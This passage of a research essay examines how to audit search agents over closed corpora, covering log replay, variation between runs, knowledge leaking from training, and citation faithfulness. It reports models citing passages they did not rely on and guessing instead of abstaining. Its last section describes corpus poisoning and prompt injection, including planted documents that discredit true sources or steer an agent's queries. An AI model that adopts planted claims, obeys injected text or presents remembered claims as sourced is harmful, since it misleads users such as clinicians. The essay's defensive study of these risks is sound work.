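If the tool is deterministic, only the choice of tool and input involves chance. To replay a run, the auditor takes each tool $\tau_t$ and input $p_t$ from the log, runs them on the snapshot and compares the output with the recorded $o_t$. Replaying doesn't require the language model, so a hospital could do it years after the provider had retired the model. A rerun, which uses the model again, will probably produce different queries. The auditor also can't predict a run's results beforehand, because nobody knows the queries in advance.

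Developers can make a model's output less random by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, to zero. But *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't remove all the variation when the model runs on a provider's servers. The provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware rounds its sums. A small rounding difference can decide between two almost equally likely words, and changing one word in a query can bring back different documents.

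Even repeating a query on the live web doesn't reliably return the same results. *DR Tulu* (2025) tested this by repeating 100 Google queries. When a query was repeated almost immediately, the two top-ten lists shared 7.67 results on average, with 5.64 in the same position. After a week, they shared 6.01, with 2.93 in the same position. The operator of a web-searching agent therefore has to store the text of the results for auditors, who can't regenerate it by repeating the search.

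### Replaying a run of three searches

Jin and colleagues' agent made three searches to answer the perfume question. The table lists what a log of that run would need to include.

| Log entry | In this run | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus version | A fingerprint of the 2018 Wikipedia passages | A mismatch could mean a faulty log or an article that someone has edited since |
| Index | The stored index itself | Some dense indexes depend partly on chance when built, so a rebuilt one can return different passages |
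| Retriever and settings | The retriever's version; three passages per search | The same query can return different passages |
| Tool calls, in order | "Curious fragrance information"; "Britney Spears birthplace"; "McComb, Mississippi location" | There is nothing to replay |
| Results, in order | The identifiers and text of up to nine passages | The auditor can search again but has nothing to compare the results with |
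| Model and instructions | The model's version, temperature and instructions; the limit of four actions | Replay still works, but a rerun may test a different system |

Retriever settings are easy to overlook but can reverse a ranking. Suppose the search tool used BM25 and the query was "Spears birthplace", with both words equally rare. Of two passages of average length, the first contains "Spears" ten times and never "birthplace", and the second contains each word once. With $k_1=0.9$, the first passage scores 1.74 times the weight of one word and the second scores 2 times that weight, so the second ranks higher. With $k_1=25$, the value that Hsu and colleagues chose for long documents, the first scores 7.43 and the second still scores 2, so the first ranks higher. An auditor who knew the query and the corpus but assumed the wrong $k_1$ could wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with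 the log.

Replaying the logged searches can reveal that an entry was altered, but not that one is missing. If someone deleted the first search from the log, the other two would still replay correctly. A careful reader might notice that a query contains the name Spears when the question doesn't, but this wouldn't prove that a search is missing, because the model could have known the name from training. The program that runs the tools should therefore write the log and number every call, so that a deleted entry leaves a visible gap in the numbering.

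### What "retrieved" should mean in a log

An agent can retrieve a document without reading any of it. Pi-Serini shows its model only a few of the 1,000 documents that a search can fetch, so Hsu and colleagues record four sets of documents for each run. Surfaced documents are those the search returned, and previewed documents are those the model saw excerpts of. Opened documents are those it went on to read, and cited documents are those it named in its answer.

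These sets differ greatly in size. GPT-5.5 averaged 13.5 searches per question, enough to surface 13,500 documents, counting repeats. It saw about 75 excerpts if it kept to the default page sizes, and it called the reading tool five times. Its searches surfaced 94.7% of the evidence, but it opened or cited only 58.9%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 94.1% and 40.9%. An operator who logged only surfaced documents would think both models had read nearly all the evidence.

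The distinction matters for the hospital with the withdrawn guideline. If the guideline only surfaced, at rank 700, its text never reached the model, though the corpus still needs cleaning. If the model previewed it, the excerpt may have contained the dose. If the model opened it, the auditor needs to know which lines it read, since Pi-Serini's reading tool returns 200 lines at a time by default. The auditor can't tell from any of the four sets whether the guideline led to the recommendation.

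A program can use the sets to check citations. Every cited document should be one that the model previewed or opened:

$$D_{\text{cited}}\subseteq D_{\text{previewed}}\cup D_{\text{opened}}$$

If a citation fails this test, the model cited a document whose text it had not seen during the run.

Commercial systems may record less. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, lists separate records for searching the web, opening a page and finding text on it. But its example of a search record contains the query and not the pages returned, so an auditor with only that record couldn't identify those pages. OpenAI stores these records for 30 days if the developer has storage switched on, so a hospital that begins investigating a March answer in June needs its own copy.

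### Searching without a ranked list

An agent that searches with shell commands such as grep produces no ranked list. If a BM25 search ranks the right guideline seventh and the tool displays five results, the log shows a near miss. But grep prints nothing about a document with no match, so an auditor can't tell a near miss from an irrelevant file. *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, which studies command-line search, therefore counts a document as surfaced only if it appears in the recorded output. Zhuang and colleagues warn that figures based on this count aren't directly comparable with those for ranked search.

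A grep command has an exact meaning. If it finds nothing in a pinned folder, no line there matches the pattern, whereas a document missing from BM25 results may only have ranked too low. But replaying a grep command may not reproduce exactly the lines the agent saw, because agents often keep only the first 30 or so lines of output, and some search programs scan files in parallel and print matches in whatever order they find them.

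Long runs are also harder to reconstruct when the agent removes old tool results from the model's input. In one setting, the agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* does this once tool results exceed 240,000 characters in total, replacing those from all but the most recent 12 turns with short placeholders. Saving only the model's final input would therefore lose the earlier evidence. The log needs to include both the full output of each command and the shortened version the model received.

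Shell logs are also long. When Zhuang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a shell over the whole corpus, it issued about 90 commands per question. Their system, which first uses BM25 to copy files into a folder, reached the same accuracy with the same model while averaging 13 searches and 9 shell commands. The folder also serves as a partial record of the search. Only the search tool can add files to it, and files stay there until the run ends, so a final listing covers every corpus document that the shell commands could have reached.

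### How much do repeated runs differ?

Replaying a search can confirm what happened in one run, and running it again shows how much the result depended on chance. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions about software products to a deployed Adobe system ten times each, keeping the model, tools and documents the same. The agent found the right page in a single run 61.5% of the time. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten for only 50.9%.

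A simpler system that searched once found the right page for 61.8% of questions. If its query and retriever were deterministic, it would get the same result every time, so it would find the right page in all ten runs for the same 61.8% of questions. The agent's reports were much more comprehensive, but its freedom made it less dependable at finding the right page and did not help it find the page more often.

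Gupta and colleagues compared every pair of runs on the same question, using a language model to judge whether the answers were equivalent. The answers differed in 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or 24%. In 44% of the differing pairs, the runs first diverged at a search step, most often because one run sent more queries at once in the first round. In another 18%, the search steps matched and only the answer differed. In one such pair, one answer was that users cannot reset a production sandbox (a separate working area in the software), and the other was that they can, "with caution".

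The first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the cause of their different answers. Zhai and colleagues tested causes by making one part of an agent random at a time and setting the temperature of the others to zero. They ran each of 20 questions ten times, using a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. Randomness in the first step affected the final reports more than randomness in later steps, and randomness in the agent's reasoning mattered more than randomness in writing queries. A change in reasoning often first becomes visible as a different query, so a query can be the first visible difference between two runs even when the randomness came from the reasoning.

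Whether documents or answers vary more seems to depend on what the agent searches. Zhai and colleagues ran a second test with a larger model, again with 20 questions and stable search results. They measured disagreement between two runs as $1-s/n$, where each run has $n$ items and the two share $s$ of them. Disagreement was 0.83 for individual findings and 0.62 for citations, so two runs typically shared about a sixth of their findings and more than a third of their sources. The two runs' final answers differed 62% of the time.

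Sources can vary most on the live web. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They measured the overlap between two reports as $J$, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in the two reports combined. The median $J$ was 0.12 for people, organisations, products and other entities, and about 0.01 for web addresses. For lists of equal length, the fraction of each list that is shared is $s/n=2J/(1+J)$, so disagreement on the scale of Zhai and colleagues is about 0.79 for entities and 0.98 for addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses and shared one or two of them with another report.

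The content therefore varied about as much in both tests, while the sources varied far more on the web. That difference can't all be attributed to the web, since the systems, questions and report lengths also differed, and Pykälä and Kaski used only one prompt. Two addresses can also lead to pages with the same facts. Still, for that prompt, trial runs would be a poor guide to what later runs would contain, because even the tenth report added new entities at almost the same rate as the earlier ones. None of these tests measured queries, documents and answers on one scale, so they don't show which varies most in general.

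Benchmark averages can hide this variation because they can stay steady while answers to individual questions switch between right and wrong. *QRAE* (2026), which introduces a method for compressing what an agent has read, reports five complete runs of an ordinary search agent on BrowseComp-Plus, with an average success rate of 13.7% and a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents find and organise material, scores also barely changed between runs when every run received the same input, but they varied more when the agents did their own searching.

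An operator can use disagreement between runs to decide which answers to accept. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, with ten fixed paragraphs to search per question. Depending on the model, the ten runs on a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy for three of the models rose from between 74% and 82% for a single run to between 87% and 88%. This left about four questions in ten unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, improved by only about one point, because runs can also agree on a wrong answer.

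Operators can also make reruns more alike. Zhai and colleagues had the agent write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed format. In the early steps, the agent also generated several sets of queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set. Average disagreement fell from 0.69 to 0.47, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, though 20 questions are too few to rely much on the accuracy gain.

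### What systematic reviews already require

Medical researchers needed checkable searches long before language models existed. A systematic review gathers the studies on a narrow question according to stated rules, usually with Boolean queries such as "mammaplasty AND (infection OR sepsis)". The database returns every matching record, not just the top-ranked ones. According to *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025), specialist librarians can spend weeks on one query.

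Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) say in *PRISMA-S* that reviewers reporting these searches must name each database, give the date of the last search and reproduce every query exactly as they ran it. The date is the least useful of these for repeating a search, because PubMed, the main index of medical papers, adds records daily and revises the subject headings on old ones. A reader can use the date to exclude newer papers but can't restore the database to its earlier state. A hospital with a pinned snapshot can therefore replay a search more exactly than most published reviews allow.

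Anyone can rerun a saved Boolean query, whether a librarian or ChatGPT wrote it. With a model's query, it is still uncertain whether the query is any good and whether the model would write it again.

The quality of a model's queries depends heavily on its instructions. In 2023, Shuai Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Boolean queries were precise but missed many relevant studies. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that guiding the model through the task in steps raised F1 from 0.077 to 0.517.

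Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues tried to reproduce that work in *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024), but the original paper didn't name the version of ChatGPT it used. They inferred that it was GPT-3.5, because the submission deadline fell six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. For one of the two collections, they also lacked the original human queries in a form that PubMed accepts, so they had to copy the published scores. A log of the model version and the exact queries would have filled these gaps.

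The procedures also differed, in that Shuai Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite badly formed queries, while Staudinger and colleagues ran most models' output unchanged. A query with a misplaced bracket may retrieve nothing, and in a poorly kept log this looks the same as a search that found no relevant papers. A log should therefore record errors separately from empty results.

There is little evidence on how closely repeated queries agree. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025) measures variation between repeats as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For search strategies, this was 0.136 with the open model Mixtral 8x7B, which the paper describes as moderate, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 varied little. But two queries can get similar scores and still find different papers.

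In *Chatting Up the Next Big Thing*, researchers searched PubMed to check whether ChatGPT's ideas for new reviews were really new. For breast reconstruction, their own search returned 1,278 papers, while three search strategies proposed by ChatGPT returned 4,015, 6,052 and 7,151. The researchers counted 83 ideas as new using their own search, and 81, 81 and 77 using ChatGPT's. A conclusion can therefore be fairly stable even when the searches behind it return very different numbers of papers.

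Replaying a search can't show what it missed, but its results can be compared with a published review. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* checked ChatGPT-5's results against 59 studies from cardiology reviews by human researchers. ChatGPT-5 missed 34 of the 59, including seven key references. It also found 34 studies that the reviews had left out, 12 of them relevant.

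Reviewers' practice suggests a compromise for closed corpora. An operator could save the queries from an agent's successful run and send them unchanged to each month's snapshot. Any difference in the results would then come only from changes in the documents. Like a fixed pipeline, though, the saved queries couldn't respond to anything new in the results.

### Do the queries tell an auditor anything?

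Drexler valued a record of the resources a system calls on because it gives clues to what the system is trying to do. One of the BrowseComp-Plus runs published by Hsu and colleagues shows how much queries can reveal. The question was which school an artist had mentioned in an interview. The artist came from a town of about 114,000 people, whose name has had its current spelling since around 1316.

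Someone who reads only the queries can see within a minute where Claude Opus 4.7's search went wrong. Its first results included the name of the musician Renato Paris. It then searched for his biography, home town and music school, and for the population of Forlì in Italy, his presumed home town. GPT-5.5 first tried Warrington, found nothing useful and searched for the population and the date. Its next query named Crawley, and it eventually reached the singer Dani Sylvia.

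A program could extend the check by flagging names in a query that appear in neither the question nor any earlier result. The model must have recalled such a name or made it up.

Pi-Serini also makes the model give a reason of up to 100 words with each tool call. These reasons deserve less trust than the queries, because a query determines which documents come back, while a reason can be wrong or incomplete without affecting the search. A model's stated reasoning can also contain very little. Gupta and colleagues describe two runs on one question in which the reasoning was just a plan to search the documentation in the first run and blank in the second. Models can also be poor judges of their own work. When Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence after each run, the ratings predicted failure about as well as guessing did, and worse than disagreement between runs.

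Even a genuine query may be weak evidence of what the model needed. In the Adobe tests, the agent kept searching in 90% of the runs in which it had already found the right page.

A more practical objection is that nobody will read the logs. GPT-5's average BM25 run on BrowseComp-Plus returned up to 59,000 tokens of excerpts, which would take a person about three hours to read, while its 23 queries would take about a minute. Programs could sensibly check every log for missing steps, documents from outside the corpus and citations of unseen text, while people read the queries from a random sample. If 1% of runs contain a serious fault that the queries reveal, a sample of 100 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Reading the queries from 300 runs would take about five hours, compared with 900 hours for all the excerpts, but it would miss any fault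 that arose when the model wrote its answer.

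## Can knowledge from outside a closed corpus still reach the answer?

A search log doesn't record what a model learned in training. If the hospital deletes a withdrawn guideline from its snapshot, the search tools can no longer return it, but the model may have been trained on a copy from the web. It could still recommend the old dose and cite a current guideline beside it.

Closing the corpus limits what the model reads but does not remove what it learned in training, which is why Drexler's condition covered training as well as use. That knowledge can also influence the search, because a model that already suspects an answer can search for it by name.

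### Taking away the search, or only the evidence

The simplest test for outside knowledge is to ask a model the same questions without search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave six models four attempts at each BrowseComp question with all tools switched off. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% correctly at least once, and the six models averaged 26.1%. Allowing four attempts raises the chance of a lucky guess, but these questions are supposed to require long searches.

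Such a score shows what a model could add to an answer. To test whether it adds this when it has documents to read, researchers leave the search tool running but delete the evidence from the corpus. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, did this with 557 questions over the usual 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they filtered out every passage from the supporting articles and any other passage containing the answer. They confirmed that no passage the agents received contained the answer, so a right answer had to come from memory. The table gives percentages averaged over the two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

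| Model | Right, evidence present | Right, evidence deleted | Wrong, evidence deleted | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 4 | 82 | 14 |
| Search-R1 | 39 | 4 | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 12 | 50 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52 | 32 | 41 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | 41 | 51 | 1 |

Deleting the evidence reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy by only about a quarter, but Qwen3-8B's by almost nine-tenths. Opus almost never reported finding nothing, while about a quarter of Sonnet's runs ended without an answer. These questions concern well-known facts and have been public for years. A hospital's internal protocols would be much rarer in training data, although national guidelines might not be.

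The result was different on harder questions. *LiveBrowseComp* also deleted all the supporting documents from BrowseComp-Plus and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. The six models' average fell to 6.2%, far below the 26.1% they had reached without search, so little outside knowledge reached the answers, and reading unhelpful documents made the models lose answers they could have given from memory. But the figures count only right answers, so they don't distinguish abstentions from answers based on misleading documents, and an abstention would be much better for the user.

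Few models abstain reliably when evidence is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted supporting passages from a Wikipedia corpus and told the models that they could abstain. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often than it did with the evidence present. Training can make this worse. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions with deleted evidence, but after 100 steps of training that rewarded only correct final answers, it abstained on between 3% and 14%. Under that reward, an abstention scores no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the model's reward. The same is true of the unanswerable training questions that Zhao, Ding and colleagues found.

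### Changing what the documents say

Researchers can also give a model documents that contradict its answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open models BrowseComp-Plus questions without giving them documents, and kept the wrong answers. They then inserted each wrong answer into the conversation as the model's own confident earlier reply, and supplied passages.

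When the passages contained the right answer, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss repeated the old answer in at most 3% of responses. Nemotron 3 Nano did so in 27.5%, and in 49.1% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was right. When the passages were on the topic but lacked the answer, abstention rates ranged from under 1% for Nemotron to 57.8% for Gemma across all versions of the test. When the models did answer after a confident earlier reply, they gave the old answer 81.8% of the time.

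So a model usually relies on the documents over its memory when they contain an answer, and often answers from memory when they don't. Outside knowledge is therefore likely to affect answers most on questions the corpus doesn't cover.

Documents can also override a right answer. Yang and colleagues added short paraphrased copies of a false claim to a corpus that still contained the true source. For three Qwen2.5 models and Search-R1, one copy overturned 29% to 48% of previously right answers, and eight copies overturned 58% to 66%. Some of those right answers had presumably come from documents, so the test doesn't isolate answers the models gave from memory. It does show that an answer can follow the corpus closely and still be wrong.

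### Facts newer than the model

Another way to rule out memory is to ask about facts that didn't exist when training ended, much as Zhang and colleagues' encyclopedia does with invented facts. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before it was built, such as newly disclosed software flaws. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With live web search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so the new questions are probably no harder to search for. What the models remembered about the BrowseComp questions may therefore explain much of the drop in their scores.

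In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) combine a training cutoff with a closed corpus filtered by date. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, 207 of their own computer science projects. A system receives a project's research question as it stood when the project began and must find those papers in a corpus of about 191,000. The search tool hides anything published after the project's own paper, and the agents have no web access. The main agents use GPT-4.1 and o3, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, before any of the project papers came out.

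With this cutoff, the models can't have seen the finished papers or their bibliographies. They may still know the older papers they are supposed to find, many of which probably appeared before June 2024. The models can return only papers from the corpus, but what they remember can still shape their queries.

The GPT-4.1 agent placed 42% of the helpful papers in its top 20. A single search with the same retriever found about 44%, and the best retriever found 48%, so neither remembered knowledge nor repeated searching gave the agent an advantage.

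Kim and colleagues also measured memory directly. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the title and abstract of each finished paper and asked it to name up to 30 earlier papers without searching. For the projects' central questions, it found 31% of the helpful papers, compared with 50% when it could also search. They then checked whether a model does better on finished papers it has already seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge ends in February 2026, so they compared its results on 23 papers from before that date with its results on 23 from after it. It beat a single search by 7 points on the earlier papers and 6 on the later ones. This is no sign that having seen the papers helped, but 23 papers is a small sample.

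### Did the cited document cause the claim?

A cited document can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it to write the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and the model relied on it. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" and then look for a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The citation is then correct but not faithful, because the passage played no part in the answer.

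To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model built to cite its sources, on questions that each came with five Wikipedia passages. They copied a few words from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. When the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if that passage came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

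The highest figure is the rate at which one model cited an altered passage in one version of the test. This makes it a poor estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as the share of citations in current systems that are post-rationalized.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages in 100% of cases without the planted words and in 79% to 90% with them, so counting every citation would overstate the effect of planting. For relevant but uncited passages, where the control rate was zero, the planted words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and in 2.9% on a set of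 web texts. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had correctly cited the article on Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

Three agents trained by reinforcement learning to search, including Search-R1, did no better than the Qwen model they were built on. Their training rewarded correct answers but did not check citations. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages may simply be following instructions when it repeats the planted words in an altered passage, which could explain all these results.

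Deleting a document is a more direct test of whether it mattered. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for document $d$ and claim $c$:

$$\text{CAS}(d,c)=\Pr(c\mid d\text{ present})-\Pr(c\mid d\text{ removed})$$

Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends a certain dose in 90% of runs with the guideline and 85% without it. The guideline's score is the difference, 0.05, so it made little difference to the answer even if it states the dose word for word. A low score can also mean that another document contains the same fact. If two guidelines give the dose, deleting either one may change nothing, so both can score near zero even though the model needed one of them. The hospital can avoid this by copying its snapshot and deleting from the copy every document that supports the claim.

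A doctor who wants to verify a dose only needs a source that supports the answer, but an operator who withdraws a guideline and expects the advice to change needs that advice to have been caused by the guideline.

### Does query autonomy make the leak worse?

A model that writes its own queries draws much of what it searches for from memory, which can't happen when a fixed pipeline searches with the user's own words. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query on BrowseComp-Plus first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

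A model can base a query on memory and still support its claim with the document it finds, which must be in the corpus. Its memory may even be why the search succeeds. In *ScholarCatalyst*, an agent that searched with grep, and so had to supply the exact words itself, found 6% of the papers for central questions with GPT-4.1 and 52% with Claude Fable 5.1. Fable may be better at searching, or it may remember the finished papers, nearly all of which appeared before its knowledge cutoff.

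A model might search only for support for what it already believes. Pagadala and colleagues tested this by reminding two agents of their own wrong answer, phrased as a guess, and letting them search freely. With the reminder, the share of final answers that repeated the error rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But the reminder made no measurable difference to how much the retrieved pages varied between runs, so its effect was clearer in the answers than in the searching. Qwen3.5 repeated the error in ten runs. The page with the right answer appeared in its results in eight of them, but it opened that page in only three. The wrong answers came from the models' own weights, so agents without a reminder may have started with the same belief, which weakens the comparison.

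More searching can also correct an error. In Yang and colleagues' tests with eight false copies, agents that retrieved the true source gave the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% for agents that did not. But most agents stopped searching too soon. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 after the false copies were added. Forcing agents to search more did not solve the problem, because they had to learn what to search for next. After training on examples that continued past the copies to the true source, agents reached it nearly four times as often, but still in only 26% to 27% of runs.

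*ScholarCatalyst* gives examples of follow-up searches that helped and some that hurt, although the examples involve useful papers, not contrary ones. In one run, the agent's second query found a paper that a single search had ranked below 100th. In another, its queries drifted to transfer learning in general and missed three papers that a single search had ranked in its top 30.

Nobody seems to have given one model the same questions and the same corpus with the evidence deleted, once in a fixed pipeline and once as an agent, and counted the answers from memory. That experiment would settle the question. Khan and Bhuyan deliberately gave every model fixed passages, so their citation results don't settle it. The closest evidence comes from Chandradevan and colleagues. When the search tool reported finding nothing, Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3 searches per question on Natural Questions,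 but its rate of correct answers from memory barely changed, from 35.0% to 36.6%.

### Keeping unsupported claims out

An operator can check each claim against the snapshot before the user sees the answer. In Chandradevan and colleagues' deletion test, this check would flag every correct answer the agents gave from memory, because no passage they received contained the answer. It would miss a remembered claim that a retrieved document also supports, but a reader can verify that claim. The check should start with the passages retrieved in the run that produced the answer. A matching passage elsewhere in the snapshot supports the claim, but the model never received that passage.

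A check that looks only for exact words will reject some supported claims. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how many publications an author has, where the evidence is a web page that lists seven without stating the number. A language model can recognise this kind of support but makes other mistakes. Chandradevan and colleagues used a strict language-model filter on search results for Qwen3-8B, and it blocked 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in their two sets, but also 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

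An operator can also have the search tool report a failure instead of returning irrelevant passages. When the tool always detected missing evidence, a short explanation of the failure raised average abstention for Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The explanation had little effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

They responded better to a standing instruction to answer "unknown" when supporting evidence was missing. It raised Opus's abstention rate to about 21% without lowering its accuracy when the evidence was present. But most of the answers Opus withheld were right, a tradeoff that might satisfy an auditor but probably not a user. Its right answers from memory fell from 41% to 26%, while its wrong answers fell only from 51% to 47%.

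Yang and colleagues train abstention into the model. When the corpus contains the evidence, a right answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the evidence and a smaller amount if it didn't. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. When they have deleted the evidence, abstaining earns 1 and any answer costs $\lambda$, even one that the model correctly remembers. If the agent has retrieved the evidence and has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

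$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\quad\text{that is}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Under ordinary training ($\lambda=0$), any guess with a chance of success is worthwhile, but with $\lambda=4$, the model should guess only if it is at least 80% sure.

The common formula for weighting attempts, which Zhao, Ding and colleagues also used, undoes this. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, $\lambda$ cancels out when some attempts at an answerable question abstain and the rest are wrong, so a large penalty has the same effect as a tiny one. A penalty of just 0.1 made the model abstain on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out the division. The threshold also depends on how well the model estimates its chance of being right. In Chen and colleagues' 2025 tests with BM25, the calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was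 13.5% for GPT-5 and 69% for GPT-4.1.

A remembered fact can be useful, so an operator may prefer to mark it as unsourced rather than suppress it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or give no citation. The planting tests are a reason not to leave this to the model, since one that attaches citations after the fact would often present a remembered claim as sourced. The program that checks the claims can instead add a label such as "not found in the library".

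It also helps if the model that writes the answers has less knowledge stored from training. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) has one fixed model write the answers from evidence that search agents have collected, so that its experiments measure the evidence and not the model's memory. Without any documents, DeepSeek answered 36.7% of the 3,869 test questions correctly and Qwen3-32B answered 18.6%, so the paper uses Qwen3-32B to write the answers. That choice roughly halves the knowledge that could leak into the answers but does not eliminate it.

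## Which security risks come from each choice, and which only from the two together?

Two risks come from the corpus, because they depend on who can add documents to it. Someone can plant a false claim, and checking answers against the corpus won't catch it, because the check will find the planted document and confirm that it supports the claim. A planted document can also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as an instruction. Fixed pipelines and agents are both exposed to these risks. Letting the model write the queries brings other risks, and some of the most serious arise only when a model that writes its own queries also has a connection to the outside world.

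### Who can plant a document

Fewer people can add to a closed corpus than to the open web, but many closed corpora contain text that outsiders wrote. OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a guide to connecting models to private data and tools, gives the example of a customer-support system. Only the company can search the support requests, but any customer can submit one, including an attacker whose request contains an injection. The guide warns that the operator has to trust all the content such a connection can reach, as well as its developer.

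The hospital's library could have the same weakness if staff add manufacturers' leaflets or copy guidelines from the web. A large stored crawl, such as the 32 million pages that Qu and colleagues collected, includes whatever attackers had published on those pages before the download.

A closed, versioned corpus makes it easier to recover from a bad document. The operator can scan the corpus for suspicious text before anyone searches it and compare snapshots to find out when a bad document arrived. After deleting the document, the operator can use the search logs to list the answers it may have affected. On the web, an attacker can change a page back after an agent has read it, and nobody can list the other agents that read it.

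Corpus poisoning means planting harmful documents in the corpus. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) credits PoisonedRAG (2024) with the first systematic attack of this kind on RAG. PoisonedRAG planted five documents for each question in systems that retrieved five, and got the answer the attacker wanted more than 90% of the time. Korn objects that the planted documents can then be all the model reads. Such a test shows whether a model repeats what it is given, but not whether it can weigh a false document against true ones.

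### Does repeated searching make an agent safer?

Korn therefore planted only one document per question and compared a fixed pipeline with an agent. Both used GPT-5-mini, the same retriever and the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. The pipeline searched once and read ten passages, while the agent could search any number of times and open individual documents. Korn kept 921 questions from Natural Questions for which the top ten passages normally included a correct source. Without any planted document, both systems answered about 92% of these questions correctly.

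One version of the planted document was a plain falsehood in the style of an encyclopedia. The other was a deliberate attack, written to rank highly for the question and to dismiss sources with the right answer as outdated. The table gives the share of questions on which the system adopted the false answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly before and for which it retrieved the planted document.

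| Planted document | Fixed pipeline | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 49.3% | 14.9% |
| Deliberate attack | 81.9% | 43.8% |

The agent was much harder to fool in both cases. Korn suggests that it can look for corroborating sources and adopt the majority answer. But the attack that discredited other sources almost tripled the agent's error rate, and the agent rarely told the user about the conflict. A language model grader classified 14.9% of the agent's responses to this attack as correct and pointing out the contradiction. Only about half of the grader's classifications of this type were right, so the true figure is probably nearer 7%.

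The agent's protection may not have come from reading more text. Korn also tested a system that uses code to work through every passage of the relevant articles, typically about 2,600 passages. It did better than the agent against the deliberate attack, adopting the false answer for 24.4% of questions, but no better against the plain falsehood (16.1%). All these systems could also retrieve a true source. If a hospital has only one document on a rare drug and somebody has tampered with it, searching again won't turn up a correct one.

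*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack designed for agents that search repeatedly, using two agent designs, four open models and three sets of multi-step questions. The attack plants several documents that gradually lead the agent's follow-up queries away from the user's question. It succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. PoisonedRAG, a simpler poisoning attack, produced the attacker's intended response in at most 10% of cases. An agent's ability to react to what it reads therefore protects it from simple poisoning but also lets a more careful attacker manipulate its searches.

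PoisonedRAG's low success rate here is compatible with Korn's much higher figure for the deliberate attack. Korn's attacker wanted a plausible wrong answer to each question, while the attacker in Choi and colleagues' test wanted a harmful response unrelated to the question, which a model has more reason to reject.

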